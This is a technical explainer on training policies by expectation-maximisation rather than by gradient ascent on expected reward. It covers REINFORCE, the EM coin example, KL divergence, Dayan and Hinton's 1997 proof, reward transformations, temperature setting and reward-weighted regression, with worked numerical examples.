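# Training policies by expectation-maximisation instead of by maximising expected reward

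## Policies, expected reward and the EM algorithm

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system produces an output, receives a numerical reward that grades it, and changes its parameters accordingly. The usual method adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward. Another family of methods uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical procedure developed for estimating quantities from incomplete data. These methods treat a reward as the probability that an output was a success. They work out which outputs a successful system would have produced, fit the system to those outputs, and repeat. In 1997 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton showed that an older learning rule, Hinton's relative payoff procedure of 1989, can be understood as EM in this sense. Researchers have since applied the idea to robots, to language models that learn from their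 own correct answers, and to learning from human preferences.

A *policy* is a model that gives each possible output y a probability π(y|x), given an input x. For a robot, x is a state and y is an action; for a language model, x is a prompt and y is a response. A language model builds its response from tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length survey of the field, treats answering a single prompt as the simplest case, in which an episode consists of one input, one output and one reward.

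The *reward* r(x, y) is a number attached to an output. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 or 0, and in coding it can run a set of tests. The *expected reward* is the average reward of outputs drawn from the policy:

J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), summed over all outputs y,

and then averaged over inputs where there are several. A small case will recur. For one prompt there are three possible responses, and the reward of each is the probability that it counts as a success.

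| Response | Policy probability | Success probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The products add up to an expected reward of 0.43. This is low because the policy produces its worst response most often. A policy that always produced C would reach 0.9.

### Climbing the gradient of expected reward

For three responses anyone can do the sum. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, and the training program sees only those that it samples. It therefore needs a way to estimate the gradient of J, the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest, from samples alone. The trick is a fact of calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this into the gradient of J gives

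∇J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x).

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so we can estimate it from samples. We draw a response, compute the direction that would make it more probable, and multiply that direction by the reward. This kind of training is called *policy gradient*.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the basic form REINFORCE and gave a slightly more general rule. After each trial, every parameter changes by a learning rate times (r − b) times the derivative of the log-probability of the output, where b is a *baseline*, a reference level subtracted from the reward r. Williams proved that if all parameters share one constant learning rate and the baseline does not depend on the output just sampled, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward.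 The baseline then cancels on average because the output probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

A baseline changes how noisy the updates are. Suppose each of the three responses has an adjustable score, and the policy converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The true gradient is then −0.115 for A's score, +0.021 for B's and +0.094 for C's. Without a baseline, however, a sample of A raises A's score by 0.1 (times the learning rate), because its reward of 0.2 is positive, even though A is the worst response. Only samples of B and C, which lower A's score by 0.25 and 0.45, correct this in the long run. With a baseline of 0.43, the expected reward, a sample of A lowers A's score immediately. The average update is the same in both cases, but the variance of the update to A's score falls from about 0.051 to about 0.005.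 Williams's analysis gave no grounds for choosing among baselines, though he reported a general belief that comparing rewards with a running average worked better. Later practice supports that belief, and Murphy presents baselines as a standard remedy for the high variance of the plain estimate.

Even with a good baseline, each gradient step relies on a noisy estimate and requires a choice of learning rate, which textbook EM doesn't have.

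### Two coins and a missing record

EM addresses a problem that looks different. A statistician has data that would be easy to analyse if she also had one further piece of information that nobody recorded, called a *hidden variable*.

Somebody has two coins of unknown bias. In each round they pick one at random, with equal chances, toss it five times and record the tosses but not which coin they used. The first round gives four heads and one tail, and the second gives one head and four tails. The aim is to find the two biases that make the recorded tosses as probable as possible, which is called *maximum likelihood* estimation. If the record showed which coin was used in each round, we could estimate each coin's bias from the fraction of its tosses that came up heads. Without that information, our estimates of the biases depend on which coin we think produced each round, and our best guess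 about that depends on the biases.

EM avoids this circularity by starting from a guess, such as a 0.6 probability of heads for coin 1 and 0.4 for coin 2, and then alternating between two steps.

- The *E-step* holds the biases fixed and computes how probable each value of the hidden variable is. Coin 1 would produce the first round's sequence with probability 0.0518 and coin 2 with probability 0.0154, so coin 1 was the source with probability 0.77. For the second round the figure is 0.23.
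- The *M-step* holds those probabilities fixed and recomputes the biases, with each round counting in proportion. Coin 1 receives 0.77 of the first round and 0.23 of the second, which makes about 3.31 heads in 5 tosses, and its new bias is 0.66. Coin 2 comes out at 0.34.

Repeating both steps moves the estimate for coin 1 to 0.73, then 0.77, and it settles near 0.79, with coin 2 near 0.21. The estimates stop just short of 0.8 and 0.2, the proportions of heads in the two rounds, because a little doubt always remains about which coin produced each round. The M-step is ordinary estimation with weighted data, called *weighted maximum likelihood*, and it is the half of EM that carries over most directly to policies.

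### KL divergence and its two directions

To see why this alternation works, one needs a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from q to p is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / p(z) ),

the average, over draws from q, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p generally changes the value, since the first distribution decides which outcomes count in the average.

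This asymmetry matters whenever a policy π has to imitate a target distribution p that it cannot match exactly. KL(p ‖ π) averages over the target's outcomes, so it is large if the policy almost never produces an outcome that the target often produces, and infinite if the policy rules that outcome out. KL(π ‖ p) averages over the policy's own outcomes and penalises it for producing those that the target hardly ever produces. It can stay fairly small even when the policy drops half of the target's outcomes.

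Suppose the target gives probability 0.495 to each of two outcomes and 0.01 to a third. One candidate policy spreads its probability evenly over all three, while another gives 0.98 to one of the two common outcomes and 0.01 to each of the others. With the target first, the even policy is much closer to the target (a KL divergence of 0.36, against 1.59). With the policy first, the concentrated policy is closer (0.63 against 0.91), even though it gives probability 0.01 to an outcome that the target produces about half the time. Gutmann's *Variational Inference and Learning* compares fits in the two directions and shows two local minima for the version that averages over the fitted distribution, so the result can depend on where the fitting starts. Murphy calls the target-first direction "mode covering" and the policy-first direction "mode seeking". He adds that mode covering can keep a fine-tuned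 language model from losing its diversity and some of its original abilities.

Fitting a model π to many samples from p by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising KL(p ‖ π), the mode-covering direction, because this divergence equals the model's expected negative log-likelihood under p plus a term that depends only on p.

### Why alternating the steps cannot lower the likelihood

Write d for the recorded data, z for the hidden variable and θ for the parameters, which are the two biases in the coin example. Let q(z) be any distribution at all over the hidden variable. Teh, in *Probabilistic and Bayesian Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, builds the argument on one identity:

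log p(d; θ) = F(q, θ) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z|d; θ) ),

where F(q, θ) = Σ q(z) log( p(d, z; θ) / q(z) ).

The identity follows from writing the joint probability p(d, z; θ) as the product of p(z|d; θ) and p(d; θ). Substituting this product into F and averaging over q gives the log-likelihood minus the KL divergence. Since a KL divergence is never negative, F is a *lower bound* on the log-likelihood, and the gap between them equals the KL term.

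The E-step of EM chooses q to maximise F with θ fixed. The log-likelihood does not depend on q, so the only way to raise F is to shrink the gap between them, and setting q equal to p(z|d; θ) closes it. The M-step then changes θ to maximise F with q fixed, so F starts equal to the old log-likelihood and does not fall. Since the new log-likelihood is at least as large as the new F, it is at least as large as the old log-likelihood.

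In the coin example, the log-likelihood at the starting guess is −6.79, and the E-step makes F equal to it. The M-step then raises F to −6.70. The log-likelihood at the new biases is −6.60, which is 0.10 above F because q was computed from the old biases. The next E-step updates q, which raises F to −6.60, and the two steps repeat.

The argument holds for any M-step that increases F, even if it doesn't find the maximum. Teh credits Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) with this relaxed version, called generalised EM. Neural networks need it because nobody can compute their best-fitting parameters exactly. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, presented the two steps as maximising a single function, first in one argument and then in the other, which also justifies incomplete E-steps. However, an incomplete E-step leaves a gap between F and the log-likelihood, so a rise in F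 no longer guarantees a rise in the likelihood.

EM is also not guaranteed to reach the highest possible likelihood, only never to lower it. If both coins start with the same guess, the E-step assigns them equal probability in every round, the M-step gives each a bias of 0.5, and the procedure stays there, at a log-likelihood of −6.93. Teh lists convergence to a bad local maximum among EM's failure modes, alongside models whose likelihood has no upper limit. Policy gradients can also get stuck in poor local optima, so neither method has a clear advantage in this respect.

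### From human comparisons to a reward

For many tasks, such as summarising a text or writing a poem, no program can check the answer, so the reward must come from people. The standard pipeline, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, begins by showing raters a prompt x with two responses and asking which they prefer. A *reward model*, typically a small network on top of a pretrained language model, then learns to score responses by maximising the log-probability of the raters' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and is about 0.73 for a lead of 1 and 0.88 for a lead of 2. The language model then becomes the policy, and a policy-gradient method trains it to maximise the expected score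 minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, in this case the language model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy comes first in the divergence, so the penalty falls on responses that the original model would hardly ever have given. Murphy includes the penalty because a policy can otherwise overfit to the reward function. Direct preference optimisation, a later alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

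### The same goal, or another one?

To apply EM to a policy, we treat success as the observed data and the output that led to it as the hidden variable. The likelihood is then the probability that the policy succeeds. In the three-response example this is 0.43, the same as the expected reward. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, a change to the policy raises the log-likelihood exactly when it raises the expected reward, provided there is only one prompt and the rewards are success probabilities.

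Most training differs from that case. Rewards can be negative or unbounded, so someone must choose how to convert them into probabilities. A training set contains many prompts, and an average of logarithms differs from the logarithm of an average. Human preferences compare two responses and do not directly give the probability that either succeeds. These differences raise the question of whether EM maximises expected reward or trains the policy towards another goal.

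## Dayan and Hinton's 1997 proof that EM raises average reward

Dayan and Hinton (1997) proved in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* that, in the case they analysed, EM raises expected reward, which is also the objective of policy gradients. EM differs from policy gradients in that a single update can change the policy a great deal and still never lower the expected reward.

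The learner in their problem makes n choices at once, each of which comes out "on" or "off". Choice i is on with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, so the policy consists of n numbers. An output y is one of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of choices. Its probability π(y) is the product of pᵢ for every choice that is on and 1 − pᵢ for every choice that is off. The learner receives a positive reward r(y) for the combination as a whole, with no indication of which choices contributed to it. There is no input and no sequence of steps.

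### The relative payoff procedure

Hinton (1989) had already described the learning rule in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a survey of learning methods for neural networks. The rule applies to networks in which each connection is a random switch. On every trial the program turns each switch on with its current probability p, runs the network and computes a reward r. In the trial-by-trial version of the rule, the program then raises a switch's probability by εr(1 − p) if the switch was on and lowers it by εrp if it was off, where ε is a small learning rate.

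The batch version has no learning rate. The program observes the rewards over many trials, and then sets each probability to the share of all the reward that arrived while that switch was on:

pᵢ′ = Aᵢ / J, where Aᵢ = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over the outputs with choice i on.

J is the expected reward, the same sum taken over all outputs. The *relative payoff procedure* sets a choice's new probability to the share of the reward that comes from trials where it is on. If a choice is on in half the trials but those trials bring in 60% of the reward, its new probability is 0.6.

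The trial-by-trial version is a form of REINFORCE. For a single on/off choice, Williams derives an update proportional to r(y − p), where y is 1 for on and 0 for off, and this is the same pair of adjustments as Hinton's. Write R_on and R_off for the average reward when choice i is on and when it is off. The average change in pᵢ is then ε pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(R_on − R_off). Some algebra puts the batch rule in a similar form:

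pᵢ′ − pᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(R_on − R_off) / J.

So the batch rule's step equals the trial-by-trial rule's average step at a learning rate of 1/J. Hinton had noted that the two versions move the probabilities in the same direction. They differ in step size, and 1/J need not be small.

A large step in the direction of the gradient can lower the average reward. Suppose that turning on just one of two choices earns 3, leaving both off earns 1, and turning on both earns 0.1. If each is on with probability 0.2, the gradient points towards raising both probabilities, but raising them all the way to 1 would lower the average reward from 1.60 to 0.1. The relative payoff procedure raises both to 0.30, which increases the average reward to 1.76. Hinton reported that the batch rule always worked in practice, but wrote, "I know of no proof that it hill-climbs in expected reinforcement".

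### The proof

Let p stand for all the old probabilities and p′ for all the new ones, with policies π and π′. Dayan and Hinton start from the ratio of new to old average reward. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y) gives

J(p′) / J(p) = Σ w(y) · π′(y)/π(y), where w(y) = π(y) r(y) / J(p).

The weight w(y) is the share of the old average reward that output y contributed. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The ratio of the new average reward to the old one is therefore an average of each output's new probability divided by its old probability, weighted by w(y).

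The next step is *Jensen's inequality*, which for logarithms means that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 4, the average is 2.5 and its logarithm is 0.92, while the two logarithms average 0.69. Applied to the ratio, the inequality gives

log( J(p′) / J(p) ) ≥ Σ w(y) log( π′(y)/π(y) ).

The logarithm on the right splits into a difference. If we define

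Q(p, p′) = Σ π(y) r(y) log π′(y),

the right-hand side becomes [Q(p, p′) − Q(p, p)] / J(p). In Q the old policy supplies the weights and the new policy appears only inside the logarithm. Any p′ for which Q is at least as large as it was at p makes the right-hand side zero or positive, and then the average reward cannot have fallen. The p′ that maximises Q certainly qualifies, because keeping p unchanged was one of the options.

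It remains to find that maximum. Because the choices are independent, log π′(y) is a sum with one term per choice, and Q separates into n small problems:

Q(p, p′) = Σᵢ [ Aᵢ log pᵢ′ + (J − Aᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ′) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ′ to zero gives Aᵢ/pᵢ′ = (J − Aᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ′). The solution is pᵢ′ = Aᵢ/J, which is the relative payoff rule. Each of the small problems has only one maximum, so the rule strictly increases both Q and the average reward unless it leaves every probability unchanged.

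The proof doesn't assume that p′ is close to p, so it allows large steps. It does assume that the rewards are the same function of the output before and after the update. It also assumes that the Aᵢ and J are true averages, since Jensen's inequality compares the two policies over the same exact weights.

The guarantee that Hinton lacked in 1989 was already available as a special case of a theorem in Baum and Eagon's *An Inequality with Applications to Statistical Estimation for Probabilistic Functions* (1967). The theorem concerns polynomials with nonnegative coefficients whose terms all have the same degree, and whose variables form groups that each sum to 1. Baum and Eagon multiplied each variable by the polynomial's derivative with respect to it, then rescaled each group to sum to 1. They proved that this update strictly raises the polynomial unless it leaves the variables unchanged. If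 we treat pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ as a group of two variables, the expected reward over n choices is such a polynomial, with the rewards as coefficients, and the update reduces to pᵢ′ = Aᵢ/J. Baum and Eagon's proof uses different inequalities from Dayan and Hinton's and does not mention learning from reward, and it was Dayan and Hinton who connected the rule with EM.

### Two choices

A small example shows both the guarantee and its main weakness. A policy makes two on-or-off choices, choosing "on" with the same probability p for each. The reward is 3 if both are on, 2 if both are off and 1 if only one is on. The best policy turns both on every time.

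At p = 0.5 each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. Multiplying each probability by its reward gives contributions of 0.75 for both on, 0.50 for both off and 0.25 for each of the two mixed combinations, a total of 1.75. The first choice is on in the both-on combination and in one mixed combination, which together contribute 1.00. Its new probability of being on is therefore 1.00/1.75, or 0.571, and by symmetry the second choice has the same new probability.

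At p = 0.3 the total is 1.67, of which 0.48 comes when the first choice is on. The new probability is 0.48/1.67 = 0.287, slightly below 0.3. Repeating the rule from each starting point gives the following values.

| Updates | p, starting at 0.5 | Average reward | p, starting at 0.3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.750 | 0.300 | 1.670 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 1.837 | 0.287 | 1.673 |
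| 2 | 0.667 | 2.000 | 0.271 | 1.678 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 2.259 | 0.248 | 1.688 |
| 4 | 0.880 | 2.562 | 0.220 | 1.705 |
| 5 | 0.947 | 2.798 | 0.186 | 1.732 |
| 6 | 0.980 | 2.922 | 0.147 | 1.770 |

The average reward rises in every row of both runs, as the proof requires. It approaches 3, the best possible value, in the first run, but only 2 in the second, with both choices off.

When the first choice is on, the average reward is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and when it is off, the average is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/3, which is the dividing point. Above it, the other choice is on often enough that turning the first on raises the average reward, whereas below it, turning the first on usually produces a mismatch, which earns 1. A policy-gradient method that started both choices at the same probability would have the same dividing point, because R_on − R_off also determines the sign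 of the gradient.

The bound can also underestimate the improvement, because it comes from Jensen's inequality. On the first update from 0.5, the increase in Q guarantees that the average reward grows by at least 2.1%, but it actually grows by 5.0%.

The second run fails because the choices are independent. If the policy could give each of the four combinations any probability, each update would multiply a combination's probability by its reward and rescale. Starting from the same probabilities, 0.09 for both on and 0.49 for both off, the best combination would become the most probable after five updates. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved that unrestricted policies of this kind converge to the best policy, in a more general setting with sequences of actions. Their argument relating the improvement to the variance of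 the reward implies that, with a single action per episode, each update raises the expected reward by exactly that variance divided by the current expected reward. The increase is zero if the policy always earns the same reward. For responses A, B and C, the variance is 0.072, so one update raises the expected reward from 0.43 to 0.60.

### How reward takes the place of the likelihood

In ordinary EM, the probability of the recorded data d is Σ p(z) p(d|z), a sum over the hidden variable z. Expected reward is Σ π(y) r(y), a sum over outputs y. Dayan and Hinton match the two expressions by treating the output as the hidden variable, the policy π(y) as p(z), and the reward r(y) as p(d|z). Their mapping has no observed data, only a fixed positive reward for each output.

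The learner knows which choices it made on each trial, so they are hidden only in the sense that J sums over them. The E-step computes the weights w(y), which correspond to the probability that coin 1 or coin 2 produced a given round of tosses. The M-step maximises Q, which means fitting the policy to the outputs by weighted maximum likelihood. Hinton's rule does both steps at once, because for independent choices the fitted probability is a share of reward.

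In the two-coin example, the statistician knew how often each coin was picked and had to estimate the biases. Here the rewards, which correspond to the biases, are fixed, and EM estimates how often to pick each output. If a statistician knew the biases of both coins and had a single record of four heads and one tail, that record would be most probable if the heads-biased coin were picked every time. Similarly, repeated EM moves more and more of an unrestricted policy's probability onto the output with the highest reward, rather than making the policy produce outputs in proportion to their rewards.

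The reward can also be read as a probability of success, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant changes neither w(y) nor the rule, so any bounded positive reward can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hinton's survey already contained a version of this reading, in a comparison with genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by selection and recombination. In his simplest version, each component of a new candidate is copied from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, and the candidate's fitness is the probability that selection keeps it. A kept candidate counts as reward 1 and a discarded one as reward 0. The fraction of survivors with a given component switched on is then exactly the new probability that the relative payoff update gives for that component being on.

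### The limits of the result

The guarantee holds only for exact averages, but a learner normally has to estimate them from a limited number of trials. In the two-choice example, applying the batch rule after a single trial would move every probability to 0 or 1, because all the reward would have arrived with each choice in its current position. A trial with one choice on and the other off would fix the policy on a combination that earns 1, the worst outcome. No later trial could change this, since the other combinations would never occur again. With four trials from p = 0.5, the chance that at least one probability reaches 0 or 1 at the first update is still 0.23. With small REINFORCE steps, later trials can correct the effect of an unlucky one.

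The rewards must also be positive, because otherwise the weights w(y) would not be a probability distribution. If some rewards are negative, we can add a constant to all of them. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it slows learning. If we add 100 to every reward in the two-choice example, the first update goes from 0.5 to 0.501 instead of 0.571, because J in the denominator grows while the difference between R_on and R_off stays the same. REINFORCE can subtract such a constant as a baseline, but the relative payoff procedure can do so only if the rewards stay positive. Later methods convert rewards into positive weights in other ways, some of which change the objective.

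The procedure can also converge to a local optimum, as the run from 0.3 does. The proof gives no rate of convergence, so the average reward may rise very slowly. In the two-choice example, the rule is fast near the end, where each update leaves about a third of the remaining distance to p = 1. That fraction is the ratio of the reward for one mismatch to the reward for both on. With 100 added to every reward, the ratio becomes 101 to 103, and each update removes only about 2% of the distance.

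*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2025) applies the same argument to language models. It treats a model's written reasoning as the hidden variable and proves that expected reward does not fall if the rewards are positive, the E-step is exact and the M-step does not lower the bound. Xu acknowledges that the theorem describes an idealised procedure. The training algorithm built on it relaxes those conditions by estimating the weights from sampled answers and fitting the model with a limited number of gradient steps. The algorithm also passes the rewards through an increasing function and subtracts their average as a baseline, so answers with below-average rewards receive negative weights, which the theorem excludes.

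Xu's experiments therefore test the approximation. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the method scored 0.742 with a 7-billion-parameter model, against 0.730 for GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.808 against 0.816. The differences are small, and the method's own author reported them. The results suggest the approximation can compete with a standard method, but the 1997 proof doesn't explain why.

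### Why matching the rewards is a different goal

Sabes and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning by Probability Matching*, proposed training a policy to imitate a target distribution built from the rewards alone. The target gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly the target concentrates on high rewards. The policy is trained to minimise its KL divergence from this target. The target stays fixed if T does, whereas the EM target w(y) is the current policy multiplied by the reward, so it changes whenever the policy changes.

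For responses A, B and C, with their success probabilities as rewards and T = 1, the target probabilities are 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46. A policy that matches them exactly has an expected reward of 0.62, and further training towards that target doesn't change it. Repeated EM updates raise the expected reward from 0.43 to 0.60, 0.73 and then 0.80, and it continues towards 0.9, the reward of always giving C.

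Sabes and Jordan show that their method maximises expected reward plus T times the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. They state that this does not maximise expected reward when T is above zero. Even a policy that can match the target exactly will keep producing inferior outputs. If the policy cannot match the target, its most probable output may also not be the best one, as they illustrate by fitting a single bell curve to a reward function with two peaks.

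Sabes and Jordan regard the extra spread as useful early in training, because it keeps the learner trying different outputs. In one of their experiments, a network had to use both of its specialised units to learn the absolute-value function. Probability matching succeeded in all 50 runs, while REINFORCE succeeded in 48% of them without a baseline and in 38% with a running-average baseline. In almost all the failed runs, only one unit was active. They therefore recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it as performance improves. For A, B and C, a temperature of 0.1 already brings the target's expected reward to 0.89. At a temperature of zero, the objective is expected reward again.

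Hinton's survey also included a variant of the relative payoff procedure for matching a desired distribution. Its reward is the desired probability of an output divided by the network's current probability of producing it. If the network gives every desired output some probability, the average of this reward is always 1, so the updates cannot raise it. They instead reduce the KL divergence between the desired distribution and the actual one. Hinton credited Larry Gillick and Jim Baker with proving this reduction by adapting the proof of EM. So in 1989 he had an EM-based guarantee for matching a distribution, but none for the original rule, which maximises reward.

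## The E-step: from rewards to a target distribution

Dayan and Hinton weighted each output by its share of the average reward, which works only if every reward is positive. But a robot's reward is often a penalty, and therefore negative, and a reward model's score can take any value. So before the E-step, someone has to decide how likely an output with a given reward is to count as a success. That decision affects how far one update moves the policy and, in some cases, which policy is best.

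Let S be the event that output y is a success for input x, and p(S|y,x) its probability. In repeated EM, the reference policy π_ref, which supplies the samples, is the policy from the previous round. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of outputs among successful attempts:

q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) p(S|y,x) / p(S|x), where p(S|x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) p(S|y,x).

This is the *target distribution*, to which the M-step will fit the policy. We calculate it the same way we found the 0.77 probability that the first round of coin tosses came from coin 1. For responses A, B and C, the policy's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and dividing the products 0.10, 0.15 and 0.18 by their total gives target probabilities of (0.233, 0.349, 0.419). This update raised the mean reward from 0.43 to 0.60 in the earlier example.

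### Turning rewards into success probabilities

If a program marks each answer right or wrong, the label can serve as the success probability, with the values 1 and 0. The target is then the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If the program accepted B and C and rejected A, the target would be (0, 0.6, 0.4). B would still be one and a half times as probable as C, because both have the label 1. A training program can draw from this target by sampling responses from the reference policy and keeping those that pass. For fractional success probabilities, it can keep each response with its success probability, which in the running example would keep 43% of the samples. The label can also record that a person preferred the response.

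A numerical reward with known limits can be rescaled linearly to lie between 0 and 1. The upper limit doesn't affect the target, because it enters only through a common factor that cancels. However, the choice of which reward counts as zero affects the target greatly, as a single update from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) shows.

| Weight on each response | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r + 1 | 0.420 | 0.315 | 0.266 | 0.480 |
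| r | 0.233 | 0.349 | 0.419 | 0.598 |
| r − 0.2 | 0 | 0.391 | 0.609 | 0.743 |
| exp(r/0.2) | 0.059 | 0.159 | 0.782 | 0.795 |

Adding 1 to every reward cuts the improvement from 0.168 to 0.050. As in the two-choice example, the constant slows learning without changing which policy is best. Subtracting 0.2 speeds up the update but permanently removes A from the target. This is harmless if A really is the worst response, but if 0.2 is only the lowest reward in a small, noisy batch, the update may remove a response that should have been kept.

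The last row multiplies the reference policy by exp(r/T), the exponential from Sabes and Jordan's target. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every weight by exp(c/T), which cancels when the weights are normalised, so the target with temperature 0.2 is the same whether the rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 or 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the target in the same way as dividing the temperature by 10.

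Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, defines a yes-or-no "optimality" variable that is true with probability exp(r). A probability cannot exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or below, but Levine points out that any reward with an upper limit can meet this condition if its maximum is subtracted. In the running example, at a temperature of 0.2, this gives A, B and C success probabilities of 0.03, 0.14 and 1. C now counts as a certain success, although it actually succeeds nine times in ten. Here S is a device for producing weights, whereas a person could check its value if it were a correct-or-not label.

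The exponential also works for rewards that have no lower limit, where linear rescaling fails. Peters and Schaal (2007) faced this problem in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, where the reward for controlling a robot arm was a negative quadratic penalty on motor commands. They required a transformation that is never negative and always increases with the reward, so that the best solution stays the same. Their printed formula, τ exp(−τr), decreases as r increases, so it contradicts this requirement unless r stands for the cost. Their illustrative example supports this reading, because it has a quadratic cost in place of r.

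When each output has one fixed reward, an increasing transformation of the rewards doesn't change which output is best for a given input, but it can change the ranking of policies whose rewards vary by chance.

### Setting the temperature

The exponential target has a second derivation, which shows what the temperature trades off. Among all distributions q, it is the one that maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − T KL(q ‖ π_ref).

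If Z is the average of exp(r/T) under the reference policy, this expression equals T log Z minus T times the KL divergence from q to the exponential target. Only the divergence depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals the target, so the target maximises the expression. T is therefore the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of KL divergence from the reference policy. The running example shows the effect of different values of T.

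| Temperature | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.310 | 0.308 | 0.508 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.294 | 0.437 | 0.594 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.159 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.971 | 0.888 | 1.46 |

A very low temperature moves almost all the target's probability to C at once, which would be best if we could compute the target exactly. But a learner has only samples, and with five from the original policy there is a 33% chance that none of them is C, in which case no temperature can give C any weight. Even with more samples, a low temperature can make the fit depend on very few of them. Suppose there are 100 outputs with rewards spaced evenly from 0.01 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the ten best carry 15% of the total weight, and at 0.1 they carry 63%. At 0.01, the single best output carries 63%, and the policy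 will largely copy it, including its accidental features.

Several rounds at a high temperature can have the same effect as one round at a low temperature. If the policy can match each target exactly, five rounds at temperature 1 apply the weight exp(r) five times, for a total of exp(5r), which is the weight that one round at temperature 0.2 applies. The advantage of using several rounds is that the learner draws new samples along the way. By the fifth round, C makes up 69% of the samples instead of 20%, so the final weights are based on more samples of high-reward responses.

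Choosing the temperature T by hand is awkward because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. One can instead choose how far the target may move from the current policy and compute T from that. Peters, Mulling and Altun (2010) blamed the loss of information in policy updates for premature convergence and implausible solutions in earlier methods. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search* ("relative entropy" is another name for KL divergence), they proposed limiting that loss in each update. *Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation* (MPO), which Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) developed at DeepMind for simulated robots, uses a similar limit. Its E-step maximises the expected value of the actions while keeping the average KL divergence from the current policy below a limit ε.

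The solution is again an exponential target. To find its temperature, the program minimises

g(T) = Tε + T log Z(T),

or, where there are many states, the same expression with log Z averaged over them. The slope of g is ε minus the KL divergence of the target at that temperature. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the divergence equals the limit. With ε = 0.1, the three responses get a temperature of 0.645 and a target with a mean reward of 0.555. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the temperature would come out as 6.45 and the target would be the same.

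Someone still has to choose the limit, but one value seems to suit many tasks. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used the same settings on 18 simulated control tasks and reported stable learning on all of them. They also tried a policy-gradient variant that used the same kind of learned action values but replaced the KL limit with a hand-set entropy bonus. It performed well when the bonus was the right size, but that size differed from task to task. The comparison supports using a KL limit to set the strength of an update. It is weaker evidence for EM itself, since policy-gradient methods can use KL limits too.

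Peters and Schaal use the data to set the temperature in another way. After each round, their algorithm sets the temperature to the average cost of the sampled actions, weighted by the current exponential weights. If the cost of a response is its chance of failure, a starting temperature of 1 falls to 0.49 after one round. As the policy improves, costs fall and the weighting becomes more selective. In a small example with one state variable and one action variable, Peters and Schaal found that this adaptation made learning four times faster and helped to avoid local optima. But it also changes the transformed reward while the algorithm is maximising it. EM's guarantee applies to the policy and the temperature together, so a rise in the transformed objective can come partly from the new temperature and does not necessarily mean that the policy's expected reward has risen.

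### From single outputs to sequences of actions

Peters and Schaal worked on operational space control, where each motor command receives its own immediate reward, so their method, *reward-weighted regression*, does not need to account for time. It fits the policy to the sampled commands by weighted least squares, with the transformed rewards as weights. After about two hours of training, the commands for a simulated three-joint arm were almost identical to the analytical optimum. A seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and tracked its path nearly as well, though its commands were further from the optimum.

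Many tasks give a result only after a long series of actions. One can then treat the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, as a single output y. Its probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. The E-step weights each sampled trajectory by its *return*, the total or average of its rewards. This does not require knowing the environment's probabilities, because the samples already reflect them and they add only a policy-independent term to the fitting objective. Every action receives the weight of its trajectory.

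In *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*, Kober and Peters refined this scheme by weighting each action by only the rewards from that action onwards. Suppose a trajectory earns rewards of 0.2, 0 and 0.9 at its three steps. Weighting by the total gives each action 1.1, even though the second and third actions cannot have caused the 0.2, which came before them. The refined weights are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9, which removes a source of noise.

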